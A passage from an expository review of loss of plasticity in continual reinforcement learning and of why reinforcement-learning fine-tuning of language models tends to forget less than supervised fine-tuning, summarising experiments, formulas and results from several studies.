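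Continual backpropagation combined with a weaker weight decay of 10⁻⁴ gave the best results on the ant, with little or no loss of plasticity. On two other simulated walkers, this combination prevented the decline completely, whereas weight decay alone failed on one of them. The study doesn't report the ant's results for continual backpropagation without weight decay, because they depended too much on the exact settings.

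### Five suspected mechanisms

As the ant's network failed, most of its units became inactive. The usual hidden unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If the input is negative in every situation, the output is always zero, and so is the gradient for the unit's incoming weights. The unit can't recover unless something else changes its input. Continual backpropagation acts directly on such units, and its success is evidence that they contribute to the failure. But it also keeps weights small and features varied, so its success can't be attributed to its effect on inactive units alone. In a further test on handwritten digits, dropout, which switches off random units during training, produced about as many inactive units as ordinary training but a worse loss of plasticity.

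Growing weights are the second possible cause. They can make the loss much steeper in some directions than in others, so no single step size suits every direction. Weight decay prevents this growth and preserves plasticity, which is again evidence from an intervention, but in the ant experiment weight decay also affects how random the policy's actions are.

The third is a collapse in the rank of the internal features. Effective rank measures how many independent patterns a layer's units produce, so two units that always behave identically count as one. In the ant, a similar measure of rank fell sharply as performance collapsed. But in the digit experiments, weight decay reduced the loss of plasticity even though it lowered the effective rank below that of ordinary training.

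A high rank doesn't guarantee plasticity either, as Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) prove in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*. In one of their examples, a network receives n different inputs and has separate features for all but two of them, so its rank is n − 2, nearly the maximum. The new task requires different outputs for exactly those two inputs. The network's output weights are all zero, so no gradient reaches the hidden layer that could create the missing features, and the loss never falls. A large enough random network can remove almost all of this loss in a single step. The example is artificial, but it shows that a measure that ignores the new task can't reliably predict whether a network can learn it.

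Shrinking gradients, the fourth suspect, have a clear cause in agents that learn from a growing store of experience. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity*, consider a network that has fully fitted the data from k − 1 episodes. Its gradient on those data is zero. When episode k arrives, it makes up only 1/k of the store, so if the training targets stay the same,

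new gradient = (1/k) · gradient on the latest episode

After 1,000 episodes, each new one has a thousandth of the influence it would have alone. The proposed remedy is to sample recent experience more often, with a weight that falls linearly with age to a minimum. On a simulated running humanoid, this raised performance by 17.3 to 30.1 per cent, depending on how many updates the agent made per step. Favouring old experience reduced both gradients and performance. Changing the sampling in either direction therefore changed performance, which is better evidence than a correlation. But recent experience is also more relevant to the current policy, which might account for some of the benefit. PPO discards its data after a few updates, so this mechanism can't explain why the ant's network stops being able to learn.

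The last possible cause is sharp curvature in the loss. If the loss has curvature h in some direction, an update with step size η multiplies the distance to the minimum in that direction by 1 − ηh. When η exceeds 2/h, each update overshoots by more than the last. Of the possible causes, curvature has the most direct experimental support for the ant, and the evidence involves the policy's action noise.

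### Action noise in PPO

At each joint, the ant's torque is the network's output μ plus random noise with standard deviation σ. Training adjusts σ as well. For a single joint, the part of the log-probability that depends on μ is

log π(a|s) = −(a − μ)² / (2σ²) + terms without μ

For a Gaussian policy with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the slope of an action a's log-probability with respect to μ is (a − μ)/σ². Since a − μ is typically about as large as σ, the slope is typically about 1/σ in size, and the curvature has size 1/σ². Halving σ therefore doubles the typical slope and quadruples the curvature. As the policy becomes less random, a step size that used to be safe can become too large.

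Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, prove similar results for PPO with deep networks. They tested the results on a simulated robot arm by resetting σ to its initial value every 500 rounds of training. Gradients and curvature changed with σ at close to the predicted rates. Because each reset changed σ abruptly but left the network's weights the same, the experiment supports a causal link from σ to gradients and curvature.

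They then repeated the ant experiment with 100 random seeds and recorded σ. Both σ and the reward collapsed under standard PPO, but σ stayed higher with weight decay or continual backpropagation. In one test, they made σ follow its usual course under standard PPO but reduced the step size in proportion to σ². The ant's reward no longer collapsed, so steps too large for the curvature were a cause of the collapse. But the reward stayed slightly above 2,000, while the better methods reached about 4,000, so preventing the collapse was not enough to restore the ability to adapt.

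In a second test, standard PPO trained without weight decay, but with σ set to follow the same course as in the runs with weight decay. The rewards were comparable to those with weight decay, so for the ant, weight decay seems to help mainly by keeping the actions random.

Action noise also affects the ranking of the methods. Noise lowers reward, so a noisier policy scores lower in training than it would without it. When Grieco and colleagues ran the final policies without noise, continual backpropagation scored 20 per cent lower than weight decay, reversing the original order. They conclude that σ alone can fully explain the success of such methods. Their evidence doesn't fully support this, because they matched σ only to the runs with weight decay, not to those with continual backpropagation. Image classifiers also lose plasticity, although they have no action noise.

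After training a robot arm to reach targets, researchers locked its base joint and continued training. A single reset of σ, which controls how much the policy's actions vary, let the policy adapt within 100 rounds, much faster than without the reset. On a real arm with 50 targets, the policy with the reset scored 0.045 on average, while three policies without it scored about −0.01. The reset changed no network weights, so the old network could still learn the altered task once its actions varied more.

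### Resets and the skills they erase

The simplest way to restore plasticity is to start again with random weights. This is practical for an agent with a large store of experience, because the new network can quickly relearn from it. PPO keeps almost no old data, so after a full reset the ant has to learn from scratch. Resetting also discards features that would speed up later learning. On the 5,000th pair of image classes, the network trained with continual backpropagation reached its best accuracy after 10 passes through the data, while a new network took about 125.

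Continual backpropagation keeps most of the network, but it can still erase a skill. It scores each unit only by the unit's contribution on current data. If a unit matters only on slippery ground, its score falls while the ant trains on rough ground, and the method may replace the unit.

A fresh network can also learn from the old one before replacing it. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) developed this approach in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* to address a less visible kind of damage, lasting harm to generalisation. They trained image classifiers first on altered data, for instance with wrong labels, then on the full correct data. The classifiers eventually fitted the training images almost perfectly, but did worse on new images than a classifier trained on correct data throughout. A reinforcement-learning agent regularly goes through such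 temporary changes in its data as its policy improves.

One remedy, iterated relearning, periodically trains a newly initialised network to reproduce the current network's action probabilities and value estimates. The new network also trains on the reward, then replaces the old one without inheriting its weights. The method improved generalisation in Procgen games. But the new network trains on the agent's current data, so the method does little to preserve skills needed only in situations the agent no longer visits.

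Partial resets try to preserve the current skill without a second network. McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah (2026), in *Calibrated Partial Resets*, argue that completely replacing even a little-used unit causes an abrupt change that can destabilise training. Their method moves each unit only part of the way back to a random starting state:

w_in ← (1 − r) · w_in + r · (new random weights)

w_out ← (1 − r) · w_out

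How much of the fraction r a unit gets depends on the size of the gradients for its incoming weights, relative to the layer's average. Units at or below the average get the full r. A unit 10 per cent above average gets about a third of it, and one 20 per cent above gets about 8 per cent.

Each run trained a simulated ant for 400 million steps, with new friction every 20 million, and each method was run with 15 seeds. A collapse was a fall in reward of at least 8,000 from an earlier peak that lasted four million steps. Only partial resets had no collapses. With a threshold of 4,000, partial resets still had none, while Adam and every method that fully reset units collapsed in more than 40 per cent of runs. With a threshold of 10,000, two of the full-reset methods also had no collapses, but a run must first reach a high peak to fall that far. The reward measures how well the ant walks on its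 current ground, so the result shows that partial resets protect its present skill. It doesn't show that the ant still remembers how to walk on earlier surfaces.

Another option is to keep several policies. In *Beyond Single-Model Optimization*, Lillo and Cheney (2026) store up to 384 varied policies for each task. When a new task arrives, they briefly try some of these and continue training from the one that seems to adapt best. In a series of grid-world tasks, their agent learned more of the tasks and recovered old skills faster than agents that kept a single policy.

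### Gradual change

Most tests of plasticity switch tasks abruptly, as the ant experiment does with friction. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, asked whether this abruptness contributes to the loss of plasticity. In one test, a small network memorised random labels for handwritten digits, with new labels for each task. When the labels changed abruptly, its training accuracy fell from 100 per cent to chance after 50 tasks.

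They then blended the labels, moving the target from the old label to equal probabilities for all classes over the first half of each transition, and to the new label over the second half. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect with 50 small steps per transition but still declined with two large steps, though less than with an abrupt switch. The two-step version also passes through equal probabilities, so that stage alone can't explain the benefit of smaller steps.

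Gradually mixing examples of the new task into the old one also preserved plasticity in a small language model trained on artificial ciphers. With abrupt switching, the model's score on new text fell to 20 per cent after 50 tasks. But abrupt switching isn't always so damaging. On a task with shuffled pixels, it lowered accuracy by only about 10 points over 100 tasks.

The proposed explanation is that a small change in the task moves the bottom of the loss valley only slightly, so gradient descent can follow it. The proof assumes that the network starts near the bottom of a well-shaped valley and reaches the new bottom before the next change. In curvature measurements, the loss stayed less sharp under gradual change, which fits the explanation but only shows a correlation.

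Other evidence suggests that gradual change isn't enough. In one experiment by Dohare and colleagues, the inputs changed one bit at a time while the rule linking inputs to outputs stayed the same. The network's error still rose with every step size and all six types of hidden unit they tried. That network had only five hidden units and could not represent the rule exactly, so it may never have reached the kind of valley that the proof assumes. The collapse of the ant under constant friction is harder to explain, although the ant's changing behaviour kept altering its data. Liu and Mou tested only supervised learning, where a network's behaviour doesn't alter its data.

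### Noisy observations

Real sensors are noisy, which makes an agent's data more variable even if the environment stays the same. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, added random noise to the observations of three simulated robots. Their agents used SAC, an algorithm that learns from stored experience, for a million steps and with five seeds per setting. To measure plasticity, they repeatedly copied the critic and trained the copy to shift its outputs by small random amounts:

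plasticity = (loss before − loss after) / loss before

On a four-legged runner, noise made low plasticity more common, and most runs that learned nothing had lost almost all their plasticity. The same pattern was weaker on a walking humanoid. On an easier two-legged runner, noise left the networks more plastic on average. Bordne and Biedenkapp suggest that the noise kept them from settling too early on simple behaviour. The experimenters controlled the noise, so its effect on plasticity is causal in these tests. It is less certain that low plasticity then caused the failures, because in the worst case the critic's value estimates grew out of control, which could have ruined both plasticity and performance.

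Resetting all the networks every 200,000 steps and relearning from stored experience helped on the two harder tasks. The advantage of resetting, aggregated over all three tasks, grew with observation noise.

### Whether scale protects language models

Larger networks lost plasticity more slowly in the digit experiments. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) tests whether size could solve the problem for language models. The researchers trained eight models with 5 million to 314 million weights, excluding those that represent the vocabulary. The models learned eight languages in a repeating cycle, with 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of fresh text each time. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and measured how quickly its error fell. They then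 discarded the copy, so Vietnamese stayed new to the main model.

At first, most models got better at learning Vietnamese, because what they had learned from other languages helped. The largest improved by more than 1.5 per cent. Eventually every model got worse, starting after the first cycle in the two smallest models and after the seventh in the model with 83 million weights. The decline was slow and much milder than the ant's collapse, and differences in how much each language helped with Vietnamese often obscured it.

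The start of the decline roughly followed a power law, where P is the number of weights and T the number of 5-billion-token stages:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.8269

Doubling the size of a model therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. The formula gives these values:

| Weights | Stages before decline | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 5 | 23 billion |
| 314 million | 138 | 690 billion |
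| 1 billion | 360 | 1.8 trillion |
| 7 billion | 1,800 | 9 trillion |

The three smallest models also declined when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so their decline did not depend on abrupt switches between languages. The third model declined more slowly on the mixture. It learned Vietnamese worse than at its first test after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when the languages came in turn.

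None of the usual suspected causes of plasticity loss tracked the decline across models. In the model with 106 million weights, the average weight shrank for a dozen cycles while plasticity fell. The model with 12 million weights had one of the most severe declines, but its share of inactive units stopped rising after the fifth cycle.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues compare their formula with a 2025 study by Springer and others, which found that models with a billion weights became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining. The formula predicts that this decline starts at 1.8 trillion. For models with 7 billion weights, it predicts a decline from 9 trillion tokens, and Springer and others found no consistent harm at 2 trillion. That result is consistent with the prediction, but it tests only whether the decline starts after 2 trillion tokens. The prediction also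 extends the formula to models 22 times larger than any used to derive it.

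## Language models trained on a new task: why reinforcement learning often forgets less

How much a language model forgets when developers teach it a new task depends heavily on how they train it.

A language model is a policy network whose situation is the text so far and whose action is the next token. For a prompt x and an answer y made up of the tokens y₁ to y_H,

log π(y|x) = Σ log π(y_t | x, y₁ … y_{t−1})

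so researchers can also treat a whole answer as a single action.

Supervised fine-tuning takes good answers from people or from another model and makes them more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and the policy gradient adjusts the weights. The two update directions look alike:

supervised: average of ∇log π(y|x) over answers from a dataset

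reinforcement: average of A(x,y) · ∇log π(y|x) over answers from the model itself

The methods therefore differ in where the answers come from and in whether wrong answers also affect the weights. GRPO, a common algorithm for language models, samples several answers to each prompt and computes each answer's advantage by comparing its reward with the group's average.

### The cost of a new skill

Shenfeld and colleagues took copies of Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model with three billion weights, and trained each one on mathematics, chemistry or the use of software tools. Some copies learned by supervised fine-tuning and others by GRPO, with a reward of 1 for success, 0 for failure and no penalty for moving away from the original model. They then tested the copies on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, factual knowledge, following instructions and programming.

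Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting that each method achieved. A single run of each would not have been a fair comparison, because gentler training forgets less but also learns less. As accuracy on the new task rose, the old scores hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell substantially with supervised fine-tuning. The loss was worst in mathematics, where even a small gain in accuracy came with a large drop in the old scores.

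In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in four Qwen and Llama models with one to eight billion weights. The three new tasks were to follow precise instructions, answer general-knowledge questions, and solve Countdown puzzles, which involve combining given numbers to reach a target. A Llama model with 70 billion weights generated the answers used for supervised fine-tuning. The table gives the gain on the new task and the average loss on other tasks, in percentage points, for the two larger models. A negative loss is an improvement. REINFORCE is the simplest policy-gradient method.

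| Model and new task | Supervised, gain / loss | REINFORCE, gain / loss | GRPO, gain / loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama, knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen, instructions | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen, knowledge | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
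| Qwen, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

A smaller step size reduced forgetting in supervised fine-tuning, but the model then failed to reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with five times as many passes through the data.

### Predicting forgetting from the new task alone

Shenfeld and colleagues wanted a measurement that would predict forgetting under either method. Training language models to convergence many times takes a lot of compute, so they ran a simpler experiment with a small image network. The network first learned to recognise clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones. In the digit task it answered by naming a digit, and any even digit counted as correct for an image of an even one. The researchers then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Many different policies can do the digit task perfectly,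 just as many differently worded answers to a question can be right.

The best predictor of forgetting was KL(old‖new), averaged over images from the new task. A single quadratic curve in this quantity fitted the forgetting under both training methods, with an R² of 0.96. KL(new‖old) did nearly as well, at 0.93. Measures of how far the weights had moved reached at most 0.58, even when they emphasised parameters with high Fisher information. In the language models, the fit for KL(old‖new) was weaker, with an R² of 0.71. Measuring KL(old‖new) requires no data from old tasks, which is useful because nobody has a complete list of what a language model can do.

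They also tested the idea by intervening in the toy task, where they could calculate which labels would make the network always right while keeping it as close as possible to its old policy. Supervised training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Another network, trained to copy the outputs of one that had learned by reinforcement, showed the same trade-off between learning and forgetting as the network it copied. Forgetting in the toy task therefore depended on the policy the network ended up with, not on the algorithm used to train it.

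### Reweighting the answers a model already gives

On-policy training can only reinforce answers that the model produces, so it mostly shifts probability among answers that were already fairly likely. A dataset, by contrast, can contain answers the model would almost never give. Suppose the toy network sees a 4 and gives the probabilities in the second column below. It could become more accurate by reducing the probabilities of odd digits and scaling up those of even digits, or by imitating a teacher who labels every even digit "6".

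| Digit named | Old policy | Rescaled policy | Policy copied from the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.006 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.990 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.002 |
| 9 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| KL(old‖new) | – | 0.43 | 3.82 |
| KL(new‖old) | – | 0.18 | 2.22 |

Both new policies are right at least 99 per cent of the time, but the second is much further from the old policy, measured by KL divergence in either direction. The example does not use perfectly accurate policies because KL(old‖new) would then be infinite.

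Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, among policies that are always right, rescaling the old policy gives the smallest KL(new‖old). If the old policy was right with probability c, this smallest divergence is log(1/c). They also prove that, under certain conditions, policy gradient with a reward of 1 or 0 converges to the closest perfect policy that the network can represent. Both results concern KL(new‖old), but their best predictor of forgetting is KL(old‖new). This difference does not matter for a single prompt with no restriction on the policy, because the same rescaling minimises both divergences at any given accuracy. In a network that shares weights among many prompts, minimising one could lead to a different solution from minimising the other.

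Ordinary policy gradient also departs somewhat from exact rescaling. On average, it raises each right answer's logit in proportion to that answer's current probability, so "4" would become more likely relative to "6" and "8". This fits Tomihari's finding that answers become less varied.

Chen and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt from the original model, discarded the wrong ones and fine-tuned on the rest. The theorem seems to support this shortcut, since with unlimited samples the remaining answers would follow the rescaled policy, but the models still forgot a great deal. After training on general knowledge this way, the smallest Llama model lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3 under GRPO. Its KL(old‖new) on the new task was 39.3, compared with 4.1 under GRPO. The model moved far from the old policy even though its training data came from it, probably because it fitted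 the few sampled answers rather than the whole distribution.

Supervised training caused little or no forgetting when Chen and colleagues had Qwen models generate new answers at the start of each epoch (one pass through the prompts). Accuracy was about the same as before, or higher. This method takes less computation than fully on-policy training, which generates new answers for every update.

In *TMS*, Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026) leave out the check for correctness. They run supervised fine-tuning once, save ten versions of the model along the way, and have each version answer the training prompts. Then they start again from the original model and train it with a quarter of the weight on the dataset's answers and the rest on the saved versions' answers. They report that this preserves old abilities better than ordinary supervised fine-tuning, but not as well as reinforcement learning.

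They attribute the forgetting to training on a fixed set of answers, which suits the model less and less as it changes. As evidence, they cite a mathematics run in which the loss on held-out problems stopped falling after 1,000 steps and then rose, while the score on a science benchmark dropped. But two-thirds of that drop, from 66.9 to 52.3 per cent, came in the first 1,000 steps, when the held-out loss was still improving. The later mismatch can therefore explain only part of the forgetting.

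### Wrong answers and the advantage estimate

Lai and colleagues also reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning forgets less, but they explained it differently. Shenfeld and colleagues describe that explanation as learning from wrong answers, while Chen and colleagues describe it as a particular way of estimating the advantage. The two descriptions overlap because subtracting the group's average reward gives wrong answers a negative weight.

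Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on the chemistry task to test whether training on wrong answers affects forgetting. GRPO uses the model's own answers, both right and wrong, while a simpler version reinforces only the right ones. Supervised fine-tuning uses right answers from outside the model, and SimPO uses both right and wrong answers from outside. The model forgot little with either method that used its own answers, and it forgot about as much with SimPO as with supervised fine-tuning, so including wrong answers made little difference.

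The REINFORCE results in the table above provide similar evidence. Chen and colleagues used no advantage estimate there, so wrong answers, which earned a reward of 0, contributed nothing to the reward term of the update. Models trained with REINFORCE still forgot far less than those trained with supervised fine-tuning in most cases. In several of those cases, such as Llama on Countdown, they also learned less, and a model that changes little has less opportunity to forget. On the instruction task, Llama learned about equally well with REINFORCE and GRPO but forgot more than twice as much with REINFORCE. The advantage estimate may help somewhat, but it can't be the main reason for the difference from supervised fine-tuning.

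Chen and colleagues also removed the usual penalty on KL(new‖old) from GRPO. This made little difference except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Shenfeld and colleagues used no such penalty, so the penalty can't explain their result either.

### Two bell curves

Supervised fine-tuning minimises KL(data‖policy). Reinforcement learning with a penalty of β·KL(policy‖old policy) minimises KL(policy‖π*), where the target π* is

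π*(y|x) ∝ π_old(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

Dropping a mode adds very little to a divergence that averages over the new policy's actions, as the earlier example of an even split between two actions showed, so one might expect reinforcement learning to forget more.

Chen and colleagues show that this depends on the shape of the policy, using an example in which each answer is a number. The ideal policy has two modes. The old mode is a bell curve centred on −3 with 75 per cent of the probability, and the new mode is centred on 3.5 with the other 25 per cent. They measure learning and forgetting by how much the trained policy overlaps with each mode, on a scale from 0 to 1.

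If the policy is a single bell curve that starts near the old mode, it has to leave that mode to reach the new one. When its overlap with the new mode had risen by 0.9, the policy had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old mode under the supervised objective and 0.70 under the reinforcement objective, so supervised training forgot slightly less by this measure.

The result reverses if the policy has two bell curves, one near the old mode and a spare one centred on 0.5. The reinforcement objective moves the spare curve to the new mode and barely changes the other. The supervised objective first stretches the spare curve and then takes probability from the old one, losing 0.12 of the old overlap for the same gain. A language model can give many kinds of answer, so the case with two curves is probably closer to practice. But when the spare curve started further from the new mode, the reinforcement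 objective began to cause forgetting too.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, turn the example into theorems. In its simplest form, the modes don't overlap, the policy already has the right shape for each, and it only has to learn what share β of the probability to give the old mode. If all the data come from the new mode, the supervised loss is

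KL(data‖policy) = log(1/(1 − β))

which is 1.39 at β = 0.75 and zero at β = 0. Training therefore removes the old mode completely, however well the policy represented it. The reinforcement objective is

KL(policy‖target) = β·log(β/α) + (1 − β)·log((1 − β)/(1 − α))

which is smallest when β equals α, the old mode's share of the target.

This comparison favours reinforcement learning because it assumes that the reinforcement learning target includes the old behaviour, while the supervised data leave it out. If old examples make up a share λ of the supervised data, supervised training ends at β = λ and also retains the old mode. In reinforcement learning, replay doesn't change the best policy, but it steadies training by keeping old behaviour in the batches. If β has fallen to 0.01, a batch of 64 answers has a 53 per cent chance of containing none from the old mode. If on average a tenth of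 the batch comes from old examples, the chance falls to 0.06 per cent. The method then reweights the answers so that the average gradient stays the same.

### Forgetting through style

The bell-curve examples have no prompts, so they leave out interference between prompts. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proves that such interference can happen even if every training answer is correct.

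In their model, each prompt is a list of numbers, and one direction in the space of prompts determines whether the right answer is yes or no. Each answer has several phrasings. The network scores each phrasing by a weighted sum of the prompt's numbers and outputs the highest-scoring one.

Suppose the teacher always writes "certainly" for yes but varies the phrasing for no. Supervised training raises the score of "certainly" for prompts that resemble the new task's average prompt, including some for which the answer is no. If such a prompt was close to the boundary between yes and no, "certainly" can now get the highest score, which makes the network answer wrongly. The same error can occur on the old task. Reinforcement learning rewards all correct phrasings equally, so a network that starts with no preference among phrasings never develops one, and it continues to make no errors.

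The proof covers only a limited period of supervised training and assumes exact gradients, without the noise of sampling answers. It also assumes that the network starts with no preference among phrasings, which is unrealistic for a language model. It still shows how imitating answers can do harm that rewarding correct ones avoids.

Chen and colleagues tested the larger Llama model on ordinary conversation by comparing its replies with GPT-4's. Its win rate was 41.6 per cent before training, 42.0 per cent after GRPO on the Countdown puzzle, and zero after supervised fine-tuning on the same puzzle. The drop to zero may come partly from a change in the style of the model's replies, as well as from lost ability.

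### Weaker correlations in language models

Chen and colleagues measured KL(old‖new) for their two smallest models and found only a moderate correlation with forgetting, 0.52 across all tasks and methods. GRPO always had the smallest divergence and forgot least. But they also compared two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, one on the original model's answers and one on the larger model's. In four of six cases, the one with the larger divergence forgot less.

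The relationship between divergence and forgetting also differed across tasks. The small Llama model had a divergence of 70.6 after GRPO on Countdown and forgot nothing. After supervised training on instructions, it had a lower divergence of 61.1 but lost 26.2 points on other tasks.

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) report still weaker evidence for the relation in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*. They trained language models on documents containing new information and compared the divergence on those documents with the loss of skill in mathematics and following instructions. Across two models and two sets of documents, the eight correlations ranged from −0.55 to 0.54, and three were negative.

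Each of these correlations comes from only six runs, and none exceeds the absolute value of about 0.81 needed for statistical significance at the 5 per cent level. The runs also included no reinforcement learning, which produced the lowest divergences in the other studies. These results give the relation no support within supervised training, though they don't refute it. The divergence on the new task distinguishes reinforcement learning from supervised fine-tuning well, but it doesn't reliably predict which of two supervised runs will forget more, so Shenfeld and colleagues' term "empirical forgetting law" is too strong for language models.

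### Five unfamiliar tasks in a row

Most of these experiments taught a model one new task. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained image-and-text models on five tasks in turn: medical pictures, navigation, mathematics, visual puzzles and financial charts. They chose recent datasets on which the models did poorly at first, to reduce the chance that the models had already been trained on similar material.

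The table gives results for a model with four billion weights, which averaged about 34 per cent before training. Backward transfer is defined as before and given in percentage points. GSPO and Dr. GRPO are variants of GRPO, and continual policy optimisation is Luo and colleagues' own method.

| Method | Accuracy just after each task (%) | Accuracy at the end (%) | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
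| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8 | 40.3 | −28.1 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | −13.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 | −8.2 |
| Dr. GRPO | 55.3 | 44.7 | −13.2 |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | −17.7 |
| Continual policy optimisation | 69.7 | 67.3 | −3.0 |

Models trained with reinforcement learning do forget. After GRPO, the model's navigation score was 15.3 per cent, down from 20.8 per cent before any training. Ding and colleagues' language model had also lost mathematical skill under sequential reinforcement learning. However, supervised fine-tuning caused about twice as much forgetting as GRPO and ended with the lowest accuracy. These results are consistent with the claim that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but not with the claim that it causes hardly any.

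Task difficulty may explain part of the forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues' result implies that the minimum KL(new‖old) needed to become perfect is 0.22 for a policy that is right 80 per cent of the time, but 1.57 for one that starts at 20.8 per cent, as in navigation. In the second case, even the closest good policy is far from the old one, as the new mode was in the bell-curve example when the reinforcement objective began to forget.

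Luo and colleagues argue that researchers should measure drift on the old tasks, which the usual KL penalty leaves out. Adding that penalty to GRPO raised the final accuracy in the table, but it did not help consistently across the three model sizes they tried. Their argument rests on a bound:

|change in expected reward on an old task| ≤ B · √(H · KL / 2)

B is the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward, and H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens. KL is the per-token KL(old‖new), averaged over prompts from the old task and partial answers written by the old policy. Shenfeld and colleagues' predictor takes the two policies in the same order but uses different prompts.

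The proof starts from the fact that expected reward can change by at most B times the total variation distance between the two policies. This distance is the largest difference between the two policies' probabilities for any set of answers. Pinsker's inequality limits it to √(D/2), where D is the KL divergence between whole answers. D is the sum of the divergences at each token, or H times their average.

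For long answers the bound is very loose. With rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of 1,000 tokens, an average divergence of 0.00002 per token guarantees a change of at most 10 percentage points. At 0.002 the limit is 100 points, which guarantees nothing. A large drift can also be harmless if the model only words its answers differently. The bound gives a good reason to limit drift on old tasks, but it doesn't predict how much a model will forget.

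To limit this drift without keeping old data, Luo and colleagues start from the same approximation as elastic weight consolidation. They avoid computing the Fisher information by assuming that the weights that moved most during a task are the ones that matter most to it. After each task, continual policy optimisation adds the most-changed weights in each part of the network to a protected set. During later tasks, it penalises the average absolute change in the protected weights:

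L = L(reinforcement learning) + λ · average of |θ_i − θ_i(before the task)| over protected weights

Both the choice of weights to protect and the form of the penalty matter. The full method, which penalises absolute changes to the most-changed weights, reached a final accuracy of 67.3 per cent. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave 56.2 per cent, almost the same as GSPO alone. Protecting the most-changed weights but penalising squared changes gave 57.4 per cent. The squared penalty hardly resists very small changes, so many of them can add up, while the absolute penalty holds most protected weights close to their old values.

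Continual policy optimisation also improved general skills outside the five tasks. The model's average on eleven other benchmark scores was 59.5 per cent before training and 64.3 after it, compared with 53.1 after GRPO and 44.9 after supervised fine-tuning.

### Self-distillation

If training on a model's own answers is what prevents forgetting, other methods that do this should also prevent it. On-policy self-distillation is one such method. The model writes an answer, and a second copy, the teacher, processes the same text with extra information in its prompt, such as a correct solution. Training then moves the first copy's probabilities towards the teacher's at every token, which provides much more detailed guidance than a single reward for the whole answer.

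*Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared a version of this method, SDPO, with GRPO by training on mathematics, science, tool use and coding, in that order. SDPO learned faster at first. With a frozen teacher, it scored 56.4 per cent on mathematics just after training on it, against 44.7 for GRPO. By the end of all the training, its mathematics score had fallen to 34.4 per cent, close to the original model's 32.7, and its tool-use score was 9.9, down from the original model's 48.9. GRPO finished above the original model in every category.

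The model performed even worse when the teacher kept changing. In one version, the teacher's weights moved 5 per cent of the way towards the student's after each update, so errors and odd behaviours could pass from student to teacher and back. That model's performance collapsed after the third task and stayed near zero.

Wang and colleagues prove that SDPO's target is at least as far from the old policy, measured by KL(new‖old), as the closest policy with the same success rate. The distances are equal only if the teacher's probabilities match that closest policy's at every step. A teacher that has read one solution will usually favour its wording and reasoning over other correct answers, much as the toy teacher favoured "6" over other even digits. On-policy data is therefore not enough to prevent forgetting, because the teacher still determines what the model learns from its own answers.

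It isn't strictly necessary either. Padmanabhan and colleagues developed a kind of self-distillation for learning from documents, where there is usually no reward to optimise. The teacher, a frozen copy of the original model, reads a sentence along with the text before it. The student reads the sentence alone and learns to match the teacher's predictions by minimising KL(teacher‖student), which requires it to store information from the earlier text in its weights. The model generates no text during this training.

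The researchers taught a Qwen model with seven billion weights facts from 5,000 invented news stories. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The gentler fine-tuning and the distillation each used the step size that taught the most facts while keeping drops in instruction-following, mathematics and programming scores to about five points.

| Training | New facts | Following instructions | Mathematics |
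|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 80.7 | 49.9 |
| Fine-tuning, best for new facts | 40.9 | 65.8 | 24.5 |
| Fine-tuning, gentler | 36.3 | 76.7 | 45.2 |
| Distillation from documents | 44.2 | 77.7 | 44.3 |

Distillation taught the model more than gentler fine-tuning did, with about the same loss of old skills. Fine-tuning on the original model's rephrasings of the stories caused about as much forgetting as ordinary fine-tuning. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that training on answers sampled once from the original model is not enough to prevent forgetting.

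## Robot arms taught tasks in turn: why three 2026 studies disagree

In 2026, three research groups trained large robot policies on one task after another. Two reported that the policies forget surprisingly little, and the third reported that they forget nearly everything. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in the groups' training methods, tasks and measures.

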